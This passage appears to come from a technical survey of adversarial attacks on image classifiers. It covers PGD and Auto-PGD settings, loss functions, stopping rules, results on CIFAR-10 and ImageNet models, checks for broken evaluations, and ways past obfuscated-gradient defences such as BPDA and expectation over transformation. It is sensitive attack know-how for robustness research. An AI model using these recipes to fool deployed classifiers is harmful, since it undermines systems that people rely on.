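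| Loss | Average accuracy, most reliable fixed-step version | Average accuracy, Auto-PGD | Models on which Auto-PGD beat all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

Beating all six fixed steps is a demanding standard, because the best one differs between models and an evaluator would have to try them all to find it. Auto-PGD fell short mostly on models where the extreme step of 2ε worked best.

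The loss also matters less for a typical model than the averages suggest. With Auto-PGD, the margin loss beats cross-entropy by about 4.5 points on average, but about 2.9 of those points come from just two defences, those of Pang and of Atzmon. On models trained for l2 robustness, the choice of loss made little difference.

Doldo and colleagues dispute the advantage of Auto-PGD and report that plain PGD is often the stronger attack, but something probably went wrong in their Auto-PGD runs. For a CIFAR-10 network by Carmon and colleagues, they report 69.35% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, while Croce and Hein report 61.47% for the same network, radius and total number of steps. The two papers agree to within 0.2 points on plain PGD, at about 62%. On three of the other six networks that Doldo and colleagues tested, the two attacks are within about 1.3 points of each other. On the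 remaining three, accuracy is more than ten points higher under Auto-PGD than under plain PGD, which is a similarly suspicious gap.

Auto-PGD did slightly better than BIM in the comparison by Cinà and colleagues. Under l∞ on CIFAR-10, its targeted and untargeted versions scored 97.6% and 97.5%, and BIM scored 94.6%. On ImageNet, the targeted version scored 99.2% and BIM scored 98%. No attack that ranked first in any norm used a fixed step size.

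### Newer losses

SDM, the 2026 attack by Liu and colleagues, changes the loss during the run. In the first stage it only lowers the probability of the correct class. In later stages it maximises a ratio based on the gap in probability between the strongest wrong class and the correct one, and lowers the second-highest probability, then the third-highest, and so on. Because the probabilities sum to one, lowering some raises others, and the aim is for most of the increase to go to the strongest wrong class.

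On a ResNet-34 with four defences, SDM broke 54.3% of CIFAR-10 images on average, compared with 49.3% for PGD and 50.1% for Auto-PGD. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which doesn't rely on cross-entropy either, is a more informative comparison. It broke 52.5%, so most of SDM's lead over PGD disappears when the other attack also uses a better loss. In Liu and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 figures, Auto-PGD is slightly ahead of SDM at radii of 16/255 and above, although they state that SDM is the strongest attack at every radius.

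Lin and colleagues instead changed the projection. They let the perturbed image leave the ball during the run and added a growing penalty to the loss to bring it back. For targeted attacks, their method found 0.3–1.3% more adversarial examples than Auto-PGD with the same loss and took 11–19% less time.

All of these gains come from defended models.

### When to stop

An attack on an image can stop as soon as the classifier mislabels it. Lin and colleagues make this test stricter by rounding a copy of the image to whole pixel levels at every step and classifying the copy. If the classifier still labels the copy correctly, the attack continues from the unrounded image.

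Deciding when to stop is harder, because a flat loss curve is weak evidence that further attack would fail. In the 20-step PGD runs that Durgule recorded, the average loss levelled off before the last step, and the curves looked much alike for adversarially trained networks whose accuracy under attack was very different. The number of steps before the first wrong label separated the networks much more clearly. A plateau therefore shows that the run has stopped making progress, but gives little information about how robust the model is.

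Cycles allow a firmer decision. If none of the points in a cycle fooled the model the first time, none will later. Doldo and colleagues store a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation and end the run when one recurs. With a limit of 1,000 steps per image, the measured accuracy was identical with and without this check on all 12 defended models they tested. The savings varied widely:

| Defended model | Dataset | Steps without the check | Steps with it | Saving |
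|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 29.1 million | 2.7 million | 91% |
| ViT-B-ConvStem | ImageNet | 27.6 million | 16.1 million | 42% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 6.0 million | 0.2 million | 96% |
| Carmon and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 6.2 million | 3.4 million | 46% |
| "Improving_edm" | CIFAR-100 | 4.5 million | 4.4 million | 2% |

The method is exact only for PGD with a fixed step, no momentum and a model that always gives the same output for the same image. When Auto-PGD returns to an earlier image, its next step may differ because the momentum or the step size may have changed.

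The attack used almost all of the steps in this table on images that it never caused the model to misclassify. Where it succeeded, it took a median of two or three steps on every model. For a naturally trained network, therefore, stopping at the first wrong label accounts for nearly all of the steps saved, and cycle detection saves few more.

Evaluators can use the saved steps for restarts. Doldo and colleagues restarted the attack from a new random point whenever a cycle appeared, up to a limit of 500 steps per image. Accuracy fell by at most about a third of a percentage point, far less than it did with restarts against logit squeezing.

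Too many restarts can weaken an attack with a fixed budget. Auto-PGD did badly in Liu and colleagues' tests, where they divided a total of 20 steps among five runs, leaving only four steps for each. Cinà and colleagues found that the ART library's version of Auto-PGD scored 77.5% under l∞ on CIFAR-10, against 97.5% for the original code. One important difference was that ART used five random starts by default instead of one, so it used more of its budget at each radius and had less left to search for smaller perturbations.

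### Settings for a first run

For an l∞ test of a naturally trained model, the evidence supports a simple start:

- **Radius and step:** ε = 8/255 with α = 2/255 for CIFAR-10, or ε = 4/255 with α = 1/255 for ImageNet. Both steps are ε/4.
- **Loss:** the margin loss, followed by cross-entropy on any images that survive.
- **Length:** 50 steps from one random start, with a check for a wrong label at every step.
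- **Survivors:** Auto-PGD for 100 steps with cross-entropy, then for 100 steps with targeted DLR on each of nine wrong classes. These are the settings that Croce and Hein chose for AutoAttack.

If the classifier still labels many images correctly after the attack, it also helps to vary the number of steps. For example, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*) ran PGD with 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps and five restarts. If accuracy is still falling between the two largest step counts, the attack was too short.

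Each step needs one forward pass, which gives the loss and the label, and one backward pass, which gives the gradient. Checking the label at every step is therefore almost free, and costs only one more forward pass at the end of a run. The most that each attack can cost per image is roughly:

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 1 |
| PGD, 50 steps, one run | 51 | 50 |
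| PGD, 100 steps, five runs | 505 | 500 |
| Auto-PGD, 100 steps, cross-entropy | 101 | 100 |
| Auto-PGD, 100 steps, targeted DLR, nine classes | 909 | 900 |

On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a single 50-step PGD run takes at most about half a million forward passes and as many backward passes. If the attack stops on each image once it is misclassified, and this takes about three steps, as it does for the median image on the undefended ResNet-50, the run takes about 40,000 forward and 30,000 backward passes. Without early stopping, 1,000 steps on every ImageNet test image would take about as many passes as training on ImageNet for 100 epochs.

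## What the attack does to naturally trained CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models

PGD does not need many steps or careful settings to succeed against naturally trained networks. At the usual l∞ radii, it reduces the accuracy of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers to between 0% and about 4%. The large exception is an early ImageNet result, in which accuracy under an iterated attack stopped falling at about 26%.

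### CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues used PGD to attack two naturally trained residual networks, one ten times wider than the other, on all 10,000 test images. They set the l∞ radius to 8/255 and the step size to 2/255.

| Network | No attack | FGSM | Random step, then FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |

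Nearly all of the accuracy loss happens in the first few steps. The simple network still classifies 2,750 images correctly under FGSM, but only 120 after seven steps of PGD and 80 after twenty. Seven steps of 2/255 can move a pixel value by at most 14/255, which is less than the full width of its allowed interval.

The wide network still classifies 350 images correctly after 20 steps, against 80 for the simple one. The attack is a more likely cause of this gap than the extra width. When Mądry and colleagues computed perturbations on one naturally trained wide network and transferred them to another, the second network's accuracy was 0.0%. Adversarial examples therefore seem to exist for practically every test image, and the white-box attack failed to find some of them.

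Other naturally trained networks classify none, or almost none, of the attacked images correctly. One set of measurements comes from MadryLab's *robustness*, a software library by students in Mądry's group, and another comes from RobustBench, which tests every model with AutoAttack. As Croce and colleagues describe it, AutoAttack runs four attacks in order: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, a minimum-norm attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks.

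| Network | Norm and radius | Attack | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 (Dong and colleagues) | l∞, 8/255 | BIM, 20 steps | 92.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 (MadryLab) | l∞, 8/255 | PGD, 20 steps | 95.25% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-50 (MadryLab) | l2, 0.5 | PGD, 100 steps | 95.25% | 0.14% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Croce and colleagues) | l∞, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Croce and colleagues) | l2, 0.5 | AutoAttack | 94.78% | 0.00% |

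These networks differ in depth and width, and three research groups ran the tests with different code, so a bug in one implementation is very unlikely to explain every result of zero accuracy.

### The attack that stalled on ImageNet

In early ImageNet experiments, Kurakin and colleagues attacked a naturally trained Inception v3 on the 50,000 validation images, with two or three steps at ε = 2 and up to twenty at ε = 16 (on the 0–255 scale). They ran both untargeted BIM and their attack towards the least likely class.

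The table also gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. Without an attack, accuracy was 78.3% and top-5 accuracy was 94.1%.

| Attack | Measure | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards least likely class | Accuracy | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Towards least likely class | Top-5 | 49.3% | 18.8% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
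| Untargeted | Accuracy | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Untargeted | Top-5 | 43.1% | 34.8% | 30.2% | 28.8% |

The untargeted attack causes most of its drop in accuracy at ε = 2, and increasing the radius eightfold to ε = 16 lowers accuracy by only 5.5 points more. At ε = 16, the attack that targets the least likely class causes the model to misclassify at least 12,600 images that it still classifies correctly under the untargeted attack, so real robustness cannot explain the small additional drop. Both attacks use the same number of steps and start at the original image, so too few steps or the lack of a random start cannot explain it either.

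At ε = 16, the untargeted attack leaves the correct label in first place on 25.9% of images and in second to fifth place on only another 2.9%. So it usually either pushes the correct label out of the top five or leaves it in first place. This suggests that the attack is not just slightly weak, because a slightly weak attack should leave the correct label just below first place on many images, as both versions do at ε = 2.

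The stall occurred across several networks. Kurakin and colleagues also tried the attacks on samples of 1,000 images with four networks: two copies of Inception v3, a variant with a different activation function, and the newer Inception v4. At ε = 16, the untargeted attack caused 73–79% error on these networks, while the attack on the least likely class caused 99–100%.

The vanishing cross-entropy gradient could explain the all-or-nothing pattern, because it hampers untargeted but not targeted attacks on very confident networks. This explanation is less likely for Inception v3, though, because Kurakin and colleagues note that its training uses label smoothing by default. Label smoothing sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 1, for example at 0.9, and spreads the remainder over the other 999 classes. A network trained this way should rarely be confident enough for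 its probabilities to round to exactly 1.

Label smoothing suggests another possibility. Let q_y be the probability that training asks for on the correct class. The derivative of the smoothed loss with respect to the correct logit is

∂L/∂z_y = p_y − q_y

With ordinary cross-entropy, q_y is 1, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct logit is never positive, and an attacker who raises the loss always pushes that logit down. With q_y = 0.9, the derivative can change sign. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.80, the derivative is −0.10 and the attack works as intended. At a probability of 0.95, it is +0.05, and raising the loss makes the network more certain of the right answer. A larger radius would not help with these images. The attack on the least likely class would avoid this problem, because it lowers the loss for a class that starts with almost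 no probability.

Kurakin and colleagues define the loss in their attack as the cost function used to train the model. Taken literally, that would include the smoothing, but they don't say whether their attack code kept it, so this explanation is a conjecture. They don't discuss the stall, and they don't report the network's confidence on the surviving images or results for a loss computed from the logits. Repeating the untargeted attack with unsmoothed cross-entropy, and then with the margin loss, would probably show whether the explanation is right.

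### Later results for ResNet-50

The stall, whatever its cause, isn't a general limit on untargeted attacks on ImageNet. MadryLab ran PGD with the ordinary loss for the correct label on a naturally trained ResNet-50 with 76.13% accuracy. The step size was 2.5ε divided by the number of steps, so each run could move far enough to cross the ball.

| Norm | Radius | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
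| l∞ | 4/255 | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| l∞ | 8/255 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| l∞ | 16/255 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| l2 | 0.5 | 3.35% | 2.98% |
| l2 | 1.0 | 0.44% | 0.37% |
| l2 | 2.0 | 0.16% | 0.14% |
| l2 | 3.0 | 0.13% | 0.12% |

At 4/255, this attack reduces accuracy to 0.04%, compared with 28.1% for the untargeted attack on Inception v3. The two results aren't directly comparable because the network, the number of steps and the training all differ. But the 0.04% result shows that an attacker can make a network misclassify nearly every ImageNet image without choosing a target class.

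The model tables of Croce and colleagues also include a naturally trained ResNet-50, which has 76.52% accuracy on ordinary images and 0.00% under AutoAttack at 4/255.

### How small a radius is enough

The attacker needs far less than a radius of 8/255. On Dong and colleagues' ResNet-56, BIM needed a median change of about half of one pixel level, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store.

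Small l2 perturbations also remove most of the accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.25, half the usual size, leaves MadryLab's ResNet-50 with 7.34% accuracy after 100 steps. On ImageNet, a sixth of the usual radius leaves 2.98%. If the attacker spread that ImageNet change evenly over all 150,528 values, each would move by about a third of a level.

Some of the most detailed figures for very small radii are for photographs of faces. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, studied how an attacker can reconstruct training photographs from a face recognition network. As part of this, they ran AutoAttack on several networks, including undefended ResNets trained on the face datasets FaceScrub and CelebA. Every undefended network had 0% accuracy at their default l∞ radius of 0.031, so they repeated the test with smaller radii.

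| Faces | Network | No attack | ε = 0.0005 (0.13 levels) | ε = 0.0025 (0.64 levels) | ε = 0.031 (7.9 levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | ResNet-152 | 95.8% | 89.9% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| FaceScrub | ResNet-18 | 95.0% | 89.6% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
| CelebA | ResNet-152 | 83.8% | 67.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 85.9% | 74.6% | 8.4% | 0.0% |

On all four networks, accuracy collapses at perturbations of between an eighth and two thirds of a pixel level. This agrees well with the median of half a level for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, even though the images, networks and attack are different.

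The percentages are probably a little rough. The FaceScrub ResNet-152 has 95.8% accuracy with no attack and 96.0% under an attack with a radius of 0.00001. The attack can't raise accuracy if both figures come from the same images, so it may have been run on a sample of the test set. This 0.2-point discrepancy hardly matters compared with a drop from 89.9% to 12.2%.

### Near zero and exactly zero

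For most purposes, 0.8% accuracy under attack is as total a failure as 0.00%, but only 0.00% shows that the model can be made to misclassify every test image. At 0.8%, the model still classifies 80 of 10,000 images correctly, and it is unknown whether a different allowed perturbation would make it misclassify them.

When an undefended network still classifies a few images correctly under attack, a weakness in the attack is usually a more likely explanation than real robustness. In MadryLab's ImageNet results, accuracy falls from 0.03% at a radius of 4/255 to 0.01% at 8/255, then stays at 0.01% at 16/255. If the remaining images were just far from a decision boundary, doubling the radius should make the network misclassify some of them. Running five times as many steps doesn't lower accuracy either. This particular attack seems to get no useful gradient on those few images. Accuracy also levels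 off under the l2 attack, falling only from 0.14% to 0.12% between radii of 2 and 3.

Rounding can also make near-zero accuracy look like zero. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so each image counts for 0.01%, and an accuracy of 0.00% means that the model misclassified all of them. Dong and colleagues give only one decimal place, so their 0.0% could mean that up to four images were still classified correctly. Torp and colleagues write that all the privacy defences they tested have 0% accuracy at the default radius, but their table lists 0.4% and 0.3% for two of the networks.

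The number of test images matters for the same reason. RobustBench's published command for ImageNet uses 5,000 images, a tenth of the validation set. If the model still classifies 15 of the full 50,000 correctly under PGD, which is MadryLab's 0.03%, a random sample of 5,000 would contain 1.5 of those images on average and none about 22% of the time. So AutoAttack's 0.00% on one ResNet-50 and PGD's 0.03% on another are not evidence that AutoAttack is the stronger attack here.

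Even a measured accuracy of exactly zero applies only to the images tested. If the classifier labels none of 10,000 randomly drawn images correctly under attack, the usual 95% confidence limit still allows an accuracy of up to 0.03% on all such images, which is too low to be of much use.

### Larger networks and newer architectures

More capacity does not seem to protect naturally trained networks. Kurakin and colleagues multiplied the number of filters in Inception v3 by factors between 0.5 and 2 and measured the ratio of accuracy under attack to ordinary accuracy. Without adversarial training, the ratio was highest at an intermediate size. They suggest that networks become more robust with size until they are large enough to overfit in some respect. Mądry and colleagues found that width alone helps against a single gradient step, especially at small radii. Under PGD at 8/255, it improved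 accuracy by at most a few percentage points, and the results with transferred examples suggest that even this gain was not real.

All the networks discussed so far are convolutional. Vision transformers instead divide an image into patches and compute how strongly each patch should influence the others. They score well on RobustBench's ImageNet table, where a Swin-L transformer ranks first with 59.68% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The transformers in that table all come from work on making networks robust, so their scores don't show that the architecture itself helps. The only naturally trained entry among the 30 is the ResNet-50, which ranks last with 0.00%. The table has no naturally trained transformer to compare with it, and no classifier like CLIP, which learns from pairs of images and captions.

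PGD doesn't depend on convolution. It needs a gradient with respect to the pixels, which transformers and CLIP-type classifiers provide just as ResNets do. This is a reason to expect these models to fail at the usual radii too, but we can't infer from this how small the radius would have to be before accuracy recovers. A fair test would be to attack a naturally trained transformer and a ResNet of similar ordinary accuracy at a series of radii below one pixel level.

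Torp and colleagues have one suggestive result on pretrained backbones. A privacy defence called TL-DMI starts from a pretrained network and trains only some of its parameters on the private photographs. A FaceScrub ResNet-152 trained this way has 91.1% accuracy without an attack but 0.0% at a radius of 0.0005, where the undefended ResNet-152 still has 89.9%. On CelebA the corresponding figures under attack are 0.2% and 67.5%. A lower starting accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because a version of TL-DMI with higher unattacked accuracy on CelebA (81.4%, close to the undefended 83.8%) still has only 11.9% under attack.

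Pretraining does not guarantee more robustness, and here the pretrained networks were much less robust. This evidence covers only face recognition and one way of fine-tuning, which is too narrow to generalise from. An evaluation at 8/255 alone would have missed the difference, since both kinds of network have 0.0% accuracy there.

### Comparison with ordinary image damage

The WideResNet-28-10 that AutoAttack reduces to 0.00% accuracy handles common corruptions, such as fog and noise, much better. When RobustBench tests it on these corruptions at several levels of severity, its accuracy falls from 94.78% to an average of 73.46%. Even with the heaviest fog, it labels 74.4% of a 1,000-image sample correctly.

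| Network | Ordinary images | Common corruptions | AutoAttack, usual l∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 94.78% | 73.46% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | about 76.6% | 39.48% | 0.00% |

Croce and colleagues point out that these corruptions are visible, whereas a change of 8/255 usually is not. The network still classifies the corrupted images fairly well but fails completely on the adversarial ones, so the size of a change is a poor predictor of how much it harms the classifier. The random-noise experiment of Szegedy and colleagues had already suggested this.

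The 73-point gap partly reflects how the two scores are calculated, not just what the gradient adds. The corruption score is an average over corruption types and severities, whereas AutoAttack looks for the worst case for each image. A closer comparison would count an image as correct only if the network classifies every corrupted version of it correctly. That score could not be higher than 73.46% and would probably be much lower.

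The ImageNet row is also more worrying than the CIFAR-10 row, because ResNet-50 loses about half of its accuracy to corruptions that no adversary chose. For such a model deployed outdoors, weather may be a greater risk than PGD.

A network can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other. In the same test with heavy fog, three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks were 22.0% to 38.8% accurate, compared with 74.4% for the natural network. Croce and colleagues report that adversarial training helps on average across all the corruptions, so fog is a case where the two kinds of robustness conflict.

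### Attackers without the weights

The near-zero accuracies above all assume that the attacker has full access to the model. When the attacker lacks the weights, the same networks can appear anywhere from almost completely vulnerable to fairly safe. The table shows the accuracy of naturally trained CIFAR-10 models at a perturbation size of 8/255.

| What the attacker uses | Source | Accuracy left |
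|---|---|---|
| A separate naturally trained network | Mądry and colleagues | 0.0–10.9% |
| A separate adversarially trained network | Mądry and colleagues | 71.8–79.7% |
| A separate adversarially trained network | Dong and colleagues | 70.3–73.3% |
| The target's scores, up to 20,000 queries | Dong and colleagues | 0.0% |

The success of a transfer attack depends almost entirely on the substitute model. Perturbations from another naturally trained network of the same family work nearly as well as white-box ones, but those from an adversarially trained network mostly fail. Croce and colleagues found the same difference across the models in their collection. Dong and colleagues used an adversarially trained substitute because they wanted their attacks to work on defended models too, so a transfer attack could do better against ResNet-56 than their 70%.

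On ImageNet, an attack that is strong in the white-box setting can transfer poorly to other networks. Kurakin and colleagues took images that fooled one Inception network at ε = 16 and tried them on others. Between 47% and 59% of the FGSM images also fooled the other network, compared with 30–46% for the untargeted iterated attack and 9–15% for the iterated attack on the least likely class. The order is reversed in white-box tests. They suggest that iterated attacks may overfit to the parameters of the network they were computed on, but did not investigate this further.

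If the target returns its scores, the attacker can do without a substitute and estimate the gradient. NES, one of the methods that Dong and colleagues tested, moves the image a tiny distance forwards and backwards along a random direction u and compares the losses:

ĝ = (1/q) Σ [ L(x + σu) − L(x − σu) ] / (2σ) · u

With q = 100 random directions, NES uses 200 queries per gradient estimate, so a limit of 20,000 queries allows about 100 steps. The estimate is noisy, but PGD needs only a direction that raises the loss overall. On ResNet-56, NES needed a median l∞ change of 0.004, which is twice what BIM needed with the true gradient but still only one pixel level.

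Thousands of queries about a single image would stand out in many real systems, and a service that returns only a label gives the attacker much less information. A naturally trained classifier's white-box accuracy therefore doesn't show how vulnerable it is in practice, which depends on what it returns, how many queries it permits, and whether a similar network is publicly available.

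## Checking an attack that leaves accuracy well above zero

If PGD leaves a naturally trained CIFAR-10 model with 30% accuracy at 8/255, the attack has probably failed. Working attacks reduce the accuracy of comparable networks to a few per cent at most, and nothing in ordinary training would explain the higher accuracy. If the model is defended, 30% could reflect real resistance to the attack.

It makes sense to start with the explanations that are easy to check. The radius may be on the wrong pixel scale, the code may classify only the last point of each run, or dropout (which switches off random units during training) may still be on. Carlini and colleagues recommend running the same attack on a similar model without the defence. If accuracy does not collapse there either, the fault is in the code or the settings. For an undefended model, the natural control is another undefended model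 with a known result, such as MadryLab's ResNet-50, whose accuracy falls to 0.00% under PGD.

### Results that a working attack cannot produce

The next checks come mostly from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) and the longer checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019.

- Accuracy must not rise with the radius, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. A long plateau well above zero is suspicious too, like the one in the untargeted attack on Inception v3.
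- Accuracy must reach zero when the radius is unlimited. With pixels from 0 to 1, an l∞ radius of 1 lets the attacker replace the image with any other image, including one that the model puts in a different class. Carlini and colleagues want accuracy to reach the level of random guessing at a high radius, and the attack to succeed on every image eventually. On CIFAR-10 the first of these means 10%, which the uniform grey image already guarantees at a radius of 0.5.
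- More steps must not help the model. A run that saves its best point keeps whatever its first half found.
- Iterated attacks must beat FGSM. If FGSM leaves the lower accuracy, the iterated attack is probably stuck at a poor local maximum, or its steps are too short to reach the edge of the ball.
- White-box attacks must beat transfer and query-based attacks. Someone with the weights can do everything that someone without them can do, including trying the transferred images.
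- Random sampling must not find adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 or more random points in the ball.
- The gradient must not be zero. It is worth recording its length for every image, along with the share of entries that are exactly zero. An infinite or undefined gradient is just as useless.

Failing any of the first six checks proves that an attack missed adversarial examples. A zero gradient means that the attack had no direction to follow, but it doesn't prove that the attack missed any.

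Comparing average accuracies can miss a failure in the white-box attack. Suppose a white-box attack and a transfer attack each leave 500 of 1,000 images correctly classified. The combined accuracy, which counts only images classified correctly under both attacks, is 50% if these are the same 500 images and 0% if the two sets don't overlap. Carlini and colleagues therefore compare attacks image by image, and expect very few images on which a gradient-free attack succeeds and a gradient attack fails.

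Passing the checks proves much less. Carlini and colleagues call their own list "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation, and a recent defence shows why. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, add a small module called A3 that rescales a network's internal activations. They ran three of these checks on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with the module, and it passed them all. Accuracy fell as they raised the number of steps to 200 and the radius to 64/255, and the gradient-free attack was weaker than the white-box ones. Their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 still depend heavily on the attack:

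| Attack | Without A3 | With A3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.12% | 58.66% | 9.54 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.51% | 57.01% | 9.50 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, 30 steps | 48.19% | 52.33% | 4.14 |
| AutoAttack | 44.28% | 47.28% | 3.00 |

About two thirds of the apparent gain disappears under AutoAttack. The module may well help a little, but an evaluator who ran only PGD and the three checks would have overestimated its benefit about threefold.

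### A classic result that fails one check

The naturally trained wide network of Mądry and colleagues has 4.1% accuracy under seven steps of white-box PGD. It has 0.0% when the perturbations come from an independently trained copy of the same network, also with seven steps. The transfer attack should not be able to win, but it does so with FGSM as well:

| Target | Attack | Target's own gradients | Gradients of an independent copy |
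|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | FGSM | 32.7% | 21.3% |
| Wide | PGD, 7 steps | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| Simple | FGSM | 27.5% | 32.9% |
| Simple | PGD, 7 steps | 1.2% | 6.6% |

The simple network behaves as expected. For the wide network, the white-box attack missed adversarial examples for about 410 of 10,000 images, so the 4.1% accuracy is not evidence that the network resists attack. Mądry and colleagues say that transferred perturbations raise the loss less than white-box ones, but the plots they refer to show two other networks. They do not discuss the opposite result for the wide network.

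A likely cause is loss saturation, in which the cross-entropy gradient vanishes because the network is very confident. This would weaken FGSM most, because it relies on the gradient at the original image, where confidence is usually highest. The paper doesn't test this explanation. One reason to doubt it is that a copy with the same architecture and training should saturate about as often, yet its gradients gave perturbations that fooled the other network on practically every image. Perhaps that copy happened to be less confident. A white-box attack on the copy and a margin-loss attack on the 410 surviving images would help settle the question, and both would take little compute.

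### How a model can hide its gradients

Gradient masking can arise by accident, as in networks trained on FGSM images. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that a defence's design makes inevitable. They distinguish three kinds, each with its own remedy.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because some part of the model is not differentiable. Thermometer encoding, a defence by Buckman and colleagues, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Moving the pixel to 0.67 changes nothing, and moving it past 0.70 flips a digit, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere.

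The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real model forwards, but computes the gradient as if a smooth function stood in place of the awkward part. For thermometer encoding with l levels, digit k is 1 when x is above k/l, and the attacker differentiates this instead:

min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

Many defences clean the image before classifying it, for instance by JPEG compression. The cleaned image is close to the original, so the attacker can treat the cleaning step as the identity function in the backward pass. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack needs more iterations, but the errors tend to average out. If the attacker also uses the approximation in the forward pass, the attack works far worse, or not at all, because the attacker is then optimising against a different model.

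"Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way to Resist Adversarial Examples" reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031 for a model that combined the encoding with adversarial training. The paper's own transfer attack lowered accuracy further, to 67%, a sign that its white-box attack was too weak. BPDA reduced accuracy to 30%, well below the roughly 50% achieved by adversarial training without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had trained against a weak attack and so had not adapted to a strong one. Without adversarial training, the encoded model had 50% accuracy under the original paper's attack and 0% under BPDA.

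Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. Xie and colleagues resize each ImageNet image by a random amount and pad it at random before classifying it. A perturbation that works for one draw may fail for the next. The attacker should raise the average loss over the random transformations t, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E_t[L(t(x))] = E_t[∇ₓL(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σ ∇ₓL(t_j(x))

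where the sum runs over k random draws. This method is called expectation over transformation. Xie and colleagues had dismissed an attack over many random patterns as computationally impossible, and their strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy. Averaging brought it to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted a success only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten. For another defence, which drops random units inside the network, averaging ten gradients per step was enough to reach 0% at 0.031. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step.

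Gradients vanish or explode when a defence runs a long loop before classifying, because differentiating through the loop is like differentiating through an extremely deep network. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to move the image step by step towards a more probable one. One remedy is to search only among images that the loop would leave unchanged. If g is the loop, the attacker looks for a differentiable function h with g(h(z)) = h(z) for all z, and then varies z instead of the pixels. Athalye and colleagues found BPDA sufficient against PixelDefend, reducing its accuracy from the published 46% to 9%.

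These remedies do not always reduce accuracy to near zero. Defense-GAN, a similar defence tested on handwritten digits, still had 55% accuracy after BPDA. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been claimed, but not proved, to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two were both forms of adversarial training.

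An undefended model can have milder versions of the same problems without being any safer. Rounding pixels to whole levels during preprocessing shatters the gradient, and leaving dropout on makes it random.

### AutoAttack and its audit of published defences

Diagnosing each model by hand takes expertise and time. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them, according to Carlini and colleagues. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a test that needs no tuning. It combines four attacks that fail for different reasons. Two are forms of Auto-PGD, one with cross-entropy and one with the targeted DLR loss. The other two work differently:

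- FAB runs with nine target classes. It approximates the boundary between the correct class and the target as flat, and looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses it.
- Square Attack makes one run of up to 5,000 queries. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if the model's scores get worse. It uses no gradient, not even an estimated one.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models whose output involves no randomness. In 13 cases accuracy was more than 10 points below the published figure, and in eight of these it was more than 30 points below. The largest drop was for an MNIST defence, from 64.25% to 0.00%. Only one model scored higher than its designers had reported, by 0.03 points, and their own attack had used 180 restarts of 200 steps. Some published figures come from a subset of the test images, so the smallest differences mean little. The adversarially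 trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. Several later defences published as improvements on it had lower accuracy under AutoAttack.

The clearest case for using different kinds of attack is a CIFAR-10 defence by Xiao, Zhong and Zheng. Their network keeps only the k largest activations in a layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations survive, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient predicts those changes poorly. They reported 52.4% accuracy under attack.

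| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 79.28% |
| FAB, targeted | 79.28% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 32.34% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| All four together | 18.50% |

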